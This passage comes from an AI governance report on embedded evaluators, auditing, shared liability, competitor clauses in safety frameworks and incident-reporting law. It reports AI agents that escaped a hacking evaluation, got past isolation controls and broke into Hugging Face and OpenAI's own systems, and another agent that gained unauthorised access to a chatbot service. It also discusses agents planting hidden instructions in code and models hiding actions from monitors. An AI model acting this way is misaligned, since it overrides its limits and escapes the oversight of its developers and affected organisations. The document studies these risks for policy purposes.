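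| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably OpenAI's monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its behaviour and of monitoring | Free to publish findings |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | One report, subject to redaction and without results from internal-only models |

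Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that Goodfire's role is closer to that of a specialist contractor. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is less like an audit than the other three.

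Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an evaluator's terms. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which provides computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff that Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

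That committee will receive Transluce's complete findings. The public will see only results for released models, even though Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If the internal model turned out to be dangerous, Transluce could tell the committee but could not publish the result. A regulator or another developer with a similar model might never hear of it.

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI restrict what it can publish from conversations. For example, if an engineer mentioned that somebody had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI can also request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply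 because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

### The dispute over access

Critics argue that these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow tasks and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews were important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

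OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that the access was deep where it mattered most for judging safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord is less demanding than Altman's promise, so OpenAI could meet its terms without keeping that promise.

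The disagreement sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke of Apollo Research wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering only part of the training of one model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

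The scope is especially important because one of the four claims Apollo is supposed to assess is that models have not tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. Evidence from part of one training run could reveal an attempt, but it could not rule out attempts elsewhere in the company. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would be more useful than false reassurance, but it would leave the risk almost as poorly understood as before.

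### Making audits compulsory

OpenAI and Anthropic invited these evaluators in, but another developer could decline to. Brundage and colleagues worry about this because audits take time and money. If only careful companies agree to them, those companies fall behind while the public remains exposed to risks from the least careful ones.

State legislators have taken different approaches. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would instead make certification voluntary. The state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and certification would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. California's AB 1405, also in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct to that agency.

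SB 813 would reward certified developers with legal protection, so it depends on good certifiers. If several certifiers competed for customers, a developer could choose the most lenient and gain that protection for a weak product. AB 1405 would make it easier to identify bad auditors, but an honest auditor can still have too narrow a task. Neither approach would require anyone to assess the combined risk from ten certified developers.

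Brundage and colleagues propose further ways to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine, and people moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American companies' accounts. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

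### A clause for risks between companies

The published descriptions of the agreements do not make any evaluator responsible for assessing the combined risk from several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest. Several developers shared models and information with METR, which assessed the companies rather than individual models and plans to repeat the exercise periodically. To assess whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission, METR considered what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. The same arrangement could work for assessing the risk from several companies' systems acting together.

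A clause in each developer's contract could make this part of the auditor's task. It might read:

> The auditor shall assess harms that this company's systems could cause in combination with the systems of any other developer that has accepted this clause. It may combine the developers' confidential records for this purpose only. The company may remove its own records from the published report, but not the combined estimate or a statement that the company withheld information.

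With such a clause, an auditor could match the ten chatbot companies' records and find that they had counted some frauds twice, without showing any company another's customer data. The auditor could also use both Birch's and Alder's internal records to test whether Birch's agent obeys harmful instructions in text from Alder's model.

Publishing a total can reveal an individual company's figure if too few companies take part. Suppose Alder and Birch are the only participants, and the auditor reports 60 frauds. Alder knows that its own product accounted for 20, so it can work out that Birch's accounted for 40. With a third company, Alder could work out only the other two companies' combined figure. The clause might therefore take effect only once three or more developers had accepted it, and the auditor could round its figures.

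The companies would also have to agree who pays, or each might wait for the others to fund the study. A common fund, to which each developer contributed in proportion to its revenue, would avoid this and make the auditor less dependent on any one developer. But the clause could not bind a developer that refused to sign it. The auditor would have no authority to decide whether the total was acceptable or to order anyone to reduce it, so somebody else would have to take responsibility for that decision.

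### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes giving developers a financial reason to watch one another. If a company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. "Residual" here means the unpaid damages, not the risk that remains after safeguards.

The proposal addresses a weakness in ordinary liability. A company can lose no more than it has, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. Friedman argues that no single developer could pay in full for damage on that scale, so victims would bear the shortfall. Competition between developers further discourages spending on safety.

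American states already do something similar for insurance. When an insurer fails, a guaranty association can collect money from other insurers to pay the failed company's customers. Under Friedman's proposal, each AI developer's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula that might use its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

Suppose Alder causes a catastrophe with $100 billion in damages but can pay only $40 billion. The other developers are Birch and Cedar, a third invented company. The formula rates Birch twice as risky as Cedar.

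| Who bears the loss | Ordinary liability | Shared residual liability |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Birch | Nothing | $40 billion |
| Cedar | Nothing | $20 billion |
| Victims | $60 billion | Nothing |

Now suppose the chance of this catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, and a better safeguard would halve it at a cost of $300 million a year. The expected saving for each company is:

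yearly saving = (0.01 − 0.005) × the company's share of the damages

The safeguard costs $300 million and would save Alder $200 million a year, so Alder would not buy it alone, although the combined saving is $500 million. Under shared liability, Birch would save $200 million and Cedar $100 million if Alder bought the safeguard, so they could offer to help pay for it. If Birch contributed $80 million and Cedar $40 million, Alder would pay the remaining $180 million, and all three would be better off.

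This bargain requires Birch and Cedar to know how dangerous Alder's system is. Friedman thinks companies might therefore negotiate agreements on safety practices and outside audits. Liability could then give rivals a reason to demand the access that embedded evaluators have struggled to get. Companies might also insure one another and charge riskier members more, as some large American law firms do.

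### Free-riding and collusion

Birch and Cedar must raise at least $100 million between them before Alder will agree. Cedar might refuse to contribute, expecting Birch to pay the whole amount because Birch would still gain by doing so. That would be unfair to Birch, but Alder would get its safeguard.

Free-riding gets worse as the number of companies grows. If nine other developers shared the $60 billion equally, each would save only about $33 million a year from the safeguard. No single company would pay the missing $100 million, and at least four would have to share it for every contributor to come out ahead. Each would prefer to let the others pay. A mutual insurance fund with compulsory contributions could solve this if its members agreed on what to buy.

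Shared liability could also make a company less careful if its rivals started paying too early. Suppose they covered everything above $20 billion, even though Alder could afford $40 billion. Alder's own yearly saving from the safeguard would fall from $200 million to $100 million. Friedman mainly proposes that rivals pay only after the responsible company has paid all it can. He recognises that this could bankrupt a company well placed to prevent further harm, so he also considers exceptions, and payments that the company would have to repay over time.

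A less obvious weakness of the suggested formula is that it relies on computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how large a developer is but reveal little about how good its safeguards are. If Birch installed an excellent filter, it would still owe the same share of the damages after a catastrophe at Alder. Adding results from independent audits could make the formula fairer, but it would also give developers more reason to influence the auditors.

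Companies that meet to discuss safety might also agree to keep prices high or delay competing products. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under American antitrust law, and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. An exemption limited to exchanges of safety information, with a regulator able to read the minutes, would be less risky than a general permission to cooperate.

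Collusion over evidence may be harder to prevent. Before a catastrophe, Birch has good reason to find a defect in Alder's system and get it fixed. Afterwards, a court judgment against Alder would cost Birch $40 billion, so Birch would have a strong reason to keep quiet about what it had found. Under ordinary liability, Birch would have no such stake in protecting a competitor. Findings would be much harder to hide if an auditor reported them to a public body as it made them.

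The proposal also depends on courts holding developers liable. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". If such cases usually failed, other developers would have little reason to worry about sharing the damages.

Shared liability would give Alder and Birch a reason to examine a catastrophic interaction between their systems, since a judgment against either could cost both money. It would do much less about the combined fraud from the ten companies' chatbots. Each company could easily pay for the $100,000 in losses its own product caused each year, so the others would owe nothing for it, however large the total became. Legislators could instead base the shared payments on a year's total losses of one kind, but someone would have to estimate that total before anyone could bill the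 companies.

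## Have risks between AI developers gone unassessed?

Most of the examples so far have used invented companies, but real developers also provide some evidence. Several may relax their safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones, people can use different companies' models together, and in 2026 a test inside OpenAI led to a break-in at another company. Each of these risks crossed a boundary between organisations, but that does not prove it lacked an owner. One way to check is to ask what would have changed if somebody had named an owner beforehand. If very little would have changed, the cause was probably something else, such as a mistake, competition or the lack of a method.

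### Permission to match a weaker rival

GovAI counted thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the marginal risk of the company's models compared with its competitors'.

Three of the six companies gave themselves fairly clear permission to weaken their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker, and the other three left room to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they might lower their own safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without comparable ones. Google DeepMind wrote that it might adjust its security levels if similar public models had weaker security. The frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are vaguer. Amazon, for example, considers whether a model helps an attacker more than "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might or might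 not include a rival's chatbot.

These clauses spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. It adopted broader wording in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks with some version of the idea in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. The companies may have copied one another or responded separately to the same competitive pressure.

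The fraud example illustrates the justification. Alder's filter stops 90 per cent of frauds. Suppose Birch releases an equally capable chatbot whose filter stops only 80 per cent. If criminals can move to Birch, Alder's better filter costs money and annoys honest customers while preventing little fraud. Anthropic argued in its May 2025 policy that in such a case the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards would be "small". OpenAI argued that a rival's weak safeguards would limit how much OpenAI's own could reduce the risk.

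GovAI accepts that this is intuitively reasonable but says it is unusual. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. It is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The closest parallel is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already handle the same virus, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

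### What a company would have to know

Before relying on this argument, a company would need to establish that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk roughly unchanged.

Companies find the first of these difficult even for their own models. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and published test scores, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.

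Developers also lack a common measure of capability. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed shared limits on capability, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI published.

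Judging a rival's safeguards may be harder still. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and testing a finished model may not reveal everything its developer did to make it safe. Two companies can also achieve the same protection in different ways. GovAI adds that developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure other companies' safeguards reliably.

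If a company has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each of the three points, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 51 per cent chance of being right about all three. Its mistakes may also be biased, since a company under pressure to release a product has a reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rival's.

Whether the total risk of deliberate misuse would stay the same depends on how criminals behave. GovAI lists three conditions that would have to hold for that to happen. The table applies them to Alder and Birch.

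| What would have to be true | How it could be false | GovAI's view |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals know about Birch's weaker filter | Alder's chatbot is better known, so they try that one | Questionable |
| They can easily switch to Birch | They already use Alder's chatbot and find Birch's harder to set up | Questionable |
| Using both chatbots is no better than using one | Alder's writes better letters, and Birch's imitates voices | Unlikely |

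The argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so a second careless company adds new victims. The argument is weaker still for models that might escape human control. If each inadequately protected model independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does so is almost 2 per cent with two models and 9.6 per cent with ten. GovAI warns that escaped models might also interact, which could make the danger greater than these figures.

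### How small increases accumulate

OpenAI attached conditions to the clause in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first rigorously confirm that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would also announce the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

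The last condition is less demanding than it sounds, because Alder could meet it while both companies' filters got worse. If Birch's filter stops 80 per cent of frauds, Alder could lower its own from 90 to 81 per cent and still be more protective, but it would then let through 38 frauds a year instead of 20. If Birch later dropped to 70 per cent, Alder could drop to 71, which would let through 58.

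Whether the total rises depends on what the 18 extra criminals would otherwise have done. If all of them would have succeeded with Birch's chatbot, the total stays the same. If only half would have, there are nine more frauds a year and $45,000 more in losses. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent such an increase, but whether it does depends on what counts as a meaningful increase, and the clause gives no figure.

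Without a figure, increases that look trivial one at a time can add up to a serious one. Suppose ten companies let through 200 frauds a year between them, and each decides that four more would be acceptable. Each company adds $20,000 to total losses of $1,000,000, or 2 per cent, and together they add 20 per cent. If they all do this three years in a row, annual losses rise by 60 per cent.

GovAI considers this gradual increase plausible, especially if no regulator or other body monitors the total. It also describes a faster version, in which one company abandons good practice and the rest lower their safeguards to avoid a commercial disadvantage.

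Courts might discourage developers from neglecting precautions against shared risks or weakening the safeguards they already have. GovAI gives the analogy of a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. A developer that recognised a risk, introduced a safeguard and later weakened it would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

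### The frameworks after GovAI's study

The policy that Anthropic rewrote in 2026 describes a collective action problem in which one careful developer pauses, the others carry on, and those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as doubting that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

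Under the new policy, Anthropic must explain itself when it relies on such comparisons. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, its Risk Report has to cover four further topics:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits there are in continuing
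- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation

It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to what competitors' models already do.

This is unusually close to a developer taking on part of the assessment of aggregate risk. But the duty begins only after Anthropic has found that the industry-wide risk is high, and the policy does not require Anthropic to estimate that risk regularly. A slow increase could therefore go unnoticed for some time before the extra analysis was required.

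Comparisons with competitors can also raise Anthropic's standards. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly in the lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying its own work if necessary. If a single competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay its work.

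Anthropic promises to match its competitors only if all of them are careful, so a single careless competitor would mean the promise doesn't apply. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but admits it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. GovAI notes that the rewrite did not lower any of Anthropic's existing safeguards. So far, the change has been in what the company promises for the future.

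OpenAI now has two overlapping documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, contains no competitor clause. Under it, if a model's residual risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards, whatever its rivals are doing. But OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. That framework's competitor clause might therefore allow OpenAI to relax its voluntary safeguards while a legal minimum stays in place, although OpenAI largely decides what risk is acceptable under that minimum. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

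Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework suggested that the company might adopt its own protocols only if others adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025, before GovAI's study, but kept the passage on adjusting security levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists a newer version, 3.1, from 17 April 2026, so the wording may have changed since. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google recently raised security for three types of dangerous capability.

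The EU's Code of Practice does not settle whether a company may use a rival as its baseline. GovAI reads the Code as allowing a company to compare its model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft, but finds the Code less clear about other safeguards. OpenAI relies on a separate provision, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, when deciding whether to update the report it must keep on each of its most capable models. If a model qualifies, OpenAI will not consider an update necessary.

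Comparing a model with a safe one is more defensible than excusing a weak safeguard because another developer's is also weak. The comparison avoids work that would probably reveal nothing new, but it provides little information about aggregate risk.

### Would an owner have helped?

The evidence on competitor clauses concerns what they allow companies to do. GovAI's brief does not describe a company that used its clause to lower a safeguard. The accumulation of risk is therefore a plausible prediction, but no one has measured it.

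Part of the problem is that no one is responsible for assessing risk across developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that responsibility is also unclear inside the companies. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. The paper also warns that developers could collectively weaken their standards by comparing themselves with competitors. A public body with access to several developers' records could check whether a rival's safeguards were really weaker, and could track the combined risk over time.

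Naming that body would not remove the competition, though. If Birch gains customers by weakening its filter, Alder will still be under pressure to do the same, even if somebody accurately reports what is happening. The body would need the power to set a minimum standard for both developers. It would also need better methods than developers have now, since an official with full access to both models would still have to work out how to compare them and how criminals would respond.

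### Models used together

Research from 2024, which GovAI cites, found that people could combine two models to do harm that neither could do alone. This danger was public knowledge two years before the latest frameworks, so if it has gone unassessed since then, the reason is not that nobody had thought of it.

A developer could consider such combinations under its existing rules. OpenAI considers whether a model would "materially contribute" to an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, and a model that supplied half of what an attacker needed might well qualify. OpenAI also draws on outside research and on what it learns from other models already in use. But it judges the residual risk of one model at a time, and its framework does not specifically require it to test that model alongside a competitor's.

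Anthropic's extra analysis would compare its models' capabilities with those of its rivals' models, which is no substitute for testing the models together. Two models with the same overall score might still be more dangerous together because they are good at different things. If Alder's model were worse than Birch's at everything, combining them might add less risk, even though a comparison would show a larger gap.

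Secrecy only partly excuses a failure to assess these risks. A company can usually use a rival's released product as any customer can, so it could run some tests without seeing confidential records. It would need the rival's help to study unreleased models or to learn how often criminals use both companies' products together.

The number of combinations is a more serious obstacle. If each of the thirteen organisations in GovAI's study had a single model, there would be 78 pairs to test and 286 groups of three. Whenever one organisation replaced its model, twelve pairs would need testing again. Most pairs are probably uninteresting, and a sensible tester would start with models that have different strengths, or with a very capable model and a poorly protected one. But somebody would have to develop and justify a method for choosing which pairs to test.

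Making someone responsible for assessing these risks would probably make more difference than doing the same for the competitor clauses. Researchers have already identified the danger, and companies would lose little commercially if an outside body tested a short list of combinations of models after each major release. At present, a developer can read the research, agree that it is important and reasonably conclude that testing other companies' models is not its job.

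### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had instructed them to target it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* traces the breach to internal cybersecurity evaluations, for which OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems.

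There is little doubt that OpenAI was responsible for the test environment, since it ran the evaluation and chose to reduce the safeguards. It tried to isolate the agents, so it must have recognised that they might try to get out, but it overestimated the controls.

OpenAI's rules may have made the mistake easier. Its governance framework covers released models, but covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they evade oversight. An unreleased model in a test could fall partly outside the framework even though its developer was plainly responsible for it. The earlier responsibility chart had the same gap, because every company's duties began at release.

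It is less clear who had checked the controls before the tests began. OpenAI's later changes suggest that checking was a weak point. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models now continually try to break out of its research systems, and the company monitors every internal use of a frontier model that involves tools. The results may go to an internal advisory group, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. According to ITPro, outside evaluators have also investigated the breach, but only after it happened.

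Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. For at least four days, then, Hugging Face knew about the attack while OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had caused it.

OpenAI's governance framework lists regulators, the press and users among those who might alert the company to an incident. After investigating, OpenAI reports to the authorities where the law requires and considers whether any other "external outreach" is advisable. OpenAI therefore uses its own judgement about whether to tell an affected company. A named contact at each developer, whom other companies could call about suspicious activity, might have shortened the delay and would take very few resources.

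ITPro reports that the breach led to many similar admissions, including one about an Australian government website. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts the breach among the 80 incidents he has cited against OpenAI, and blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. InfoCom reports that in another incident, an OpenAI agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task.

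Bonta's claims are allegations in a lawsuit, and OpenAI may dispute the number and the interpretation. If he is broadly right, competition would explain what went wrong better than a single engineering mistake, since thorough checks delay models that rivals are also racing to build. On either account, OpenAI was already responsible for the tests and did them badly, so formally assigning it that responsibility would have changed nothing. An independent checker with the power to stop a test might have made a difference.

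Some of OpenAI's own proposals would move in that direction. In September it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as a long-term goal, because AI models develop new abilities in ways that make the models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The documentation requirement would bring the assessment forward to the stage when an agent can first do damage. A government test shortly before release, which OpenAI also supports, would have come too late for Hugging Face.

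OpenAI also wants governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. In the July breach, this would have made OpenAI responsible for containing its agents and Hugging Face responsible for defending its computers. That division is reasonable, but Hugging Face needed defences strong enough for whatever OpenAI was testing, and it had no obvious way of knowing what that was. Developers could reduce the problem by warning likely targets, in general terms, when a new model is much better at breaking into computers.

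### Looking across the boundary without an owner

Developers have sometimes examined risks beyond their own models without being appointed to. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a joint evaluation in which each tested the other's models. GovAI mentions it as the kind of collaboration that could help companies compare their capabilities more reliably.

This is encouraging, because in the volunteer's dilemma each company would have preferred to leave the work to somebody else. But this work was relatively easy to volunteer for. Both companies already had safety tests, and each got a competitor's opinion of its models in return. Neither had to add up the harm that criminals were doing with both companies' products. The exercise also didn't require either company to repeat the tests on its next models, or give either a way to include an unwilling rival.

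The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, identified the problem of accumulating risk without a regulator telling it to. GovAI reports that the Forum warned of "risk creep" from the way companies use marginal risk and suggested that common practices across the industry might help. OpenAI lists the Forum among the groups whose feedback it may use when identifying severe risks, so such warnings could influence at least one company's decisions. However, GovAI found in October 2025 that it was still unclear what those common practices should be.

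Voluntary cooperation had not solved the information problem by the end of 2026. When OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, it accepted a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom reports that OpenAI gave this as an example of a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI still lacked this information more than a year after taking part in the joint evaluation.

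## Have risks fallen between regulators and standards bodies?

By the end of 2026 some public authorities could require several AI developers to hand over confidential safety information that rivals seldom share with each other. A risk can still fall between these authorities if none of their legal duties cover it. The July breach at Hugging Face is a useful test because it crossed a boundary between two companies, and lawyers can compare the facts with the wording of each law.

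### A bill with an exception for tests

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, looks like a response to the breach. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. It would also require them to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about them. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

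The bill covers four kinds of incident:

- A system resists a lawful instruction to shut down.
- Its unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these describes the July breach fairly well, since nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. But an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents had broken out of an internal evaluation of their hacking skills.

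OpenAI could therefore argue that it had nothing to report. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI might answer that the whole episode was part of one structured test. A court could reasonably accept either reading.

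The bill is also unclear about unreleased models. It applies to a company that offers "such technology" to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The technology in question is a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. If each model has to meet these conditions separately, an unreleased model is exempt, however dangerous it is. If a company qualifies through its products as a whole, OpenAI might have to report on its unreleased models too.

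The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle part of this, because the bill requires annual updates to the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology. The bill does not mention updating the definition of an incident, so Congress itself would probably have to narrow the exception for tests.

The draft that Lieu posted is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its writers probably did not have this breach in mind. They also had a sensible reason for the exception, since developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests and might test less if they had to report every time they succeeded. A narrower exception could cover behaviour that stays inside the test environment but not behaviour that reaches another organisation's computers.

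Even then, the department would receive incident reports from each company separately, and the bill would not require it to combine them. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

### What California receives

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025).

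The office did not think OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. LawAI, however, calls the answer "far from clear". An attack on a company's servers may injure nobody, but three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. Loss of control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

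The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. This is fairly good evidence of a gap between an authority's general job and its powers. The office exists to deal with emergencies, but none of the three companies that had lost control of AI systems seems to have owed it a report.

The office needed a broader definition to close this gap. It already had the job of receiving reports, so naming an owner would not have been enough. Fortune (2026) reported that in August, a month after the breach, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law.

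Some existing laws still applied to the breach. Thompson Coburn (2026) notes that the companies' lawyers would have had to consider duties to notify people about their data, obligations to third parties and contact with the police. California's attorney general later cited the attack in his lawsuit against OpenAI. These rules mostly deal with the consequences of an attack, whereas under a reporting duty the state could learn that a developer's containment had failed even if no one was hurt. The public learned about this attack from OpenAI and outside investigators, but a more secretive company might not have disclosed it.

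A report from OpenAI or Hugging Face alone might also have been incomplete. KQED reports that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and Thompson Coburn writes that the two companies had to combine their information to understand the whole event. SB 53 requires reports only from frontier developers, although members of the public may also submit them.

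California's office also receives information about risks that have not yet caused an incident. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, large frontier developers must send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Alder's unreleased model, which nobody had to assess under the earlier responsibility chart, could appear in such a summary. The same officials would also see Birch's summary, although the two companies would not show their summaries to each other.

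Yet the law does not require them to compare the two. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents, but the report need not cover the internal-use summaries. Suppose Alder reports in its summary that its agents sometimes leave hidden instructions in shared code, and Birch reports in its own that its agents obey instructions they find in code. Each company might think its own risk small. An attentive official could see the connection, but nobody would be neglecting a duty by missing it.

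The annual report will also leave out harms that are individually too small to count as incidents. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk has the same weakness. If Snow's interpretation stands, the Hugging Face breach will be missing from California's first annual report too.

The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that they do not have to. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires them to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before sharing anything. The list of recipients omits foreign regulators and companies that an incident might have affected. The reports are exempt from California's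 public records law, which may encourage developers to be frank but makes it harder for outsiders to notice a pattern that the office has missed.

### The same definition in three states

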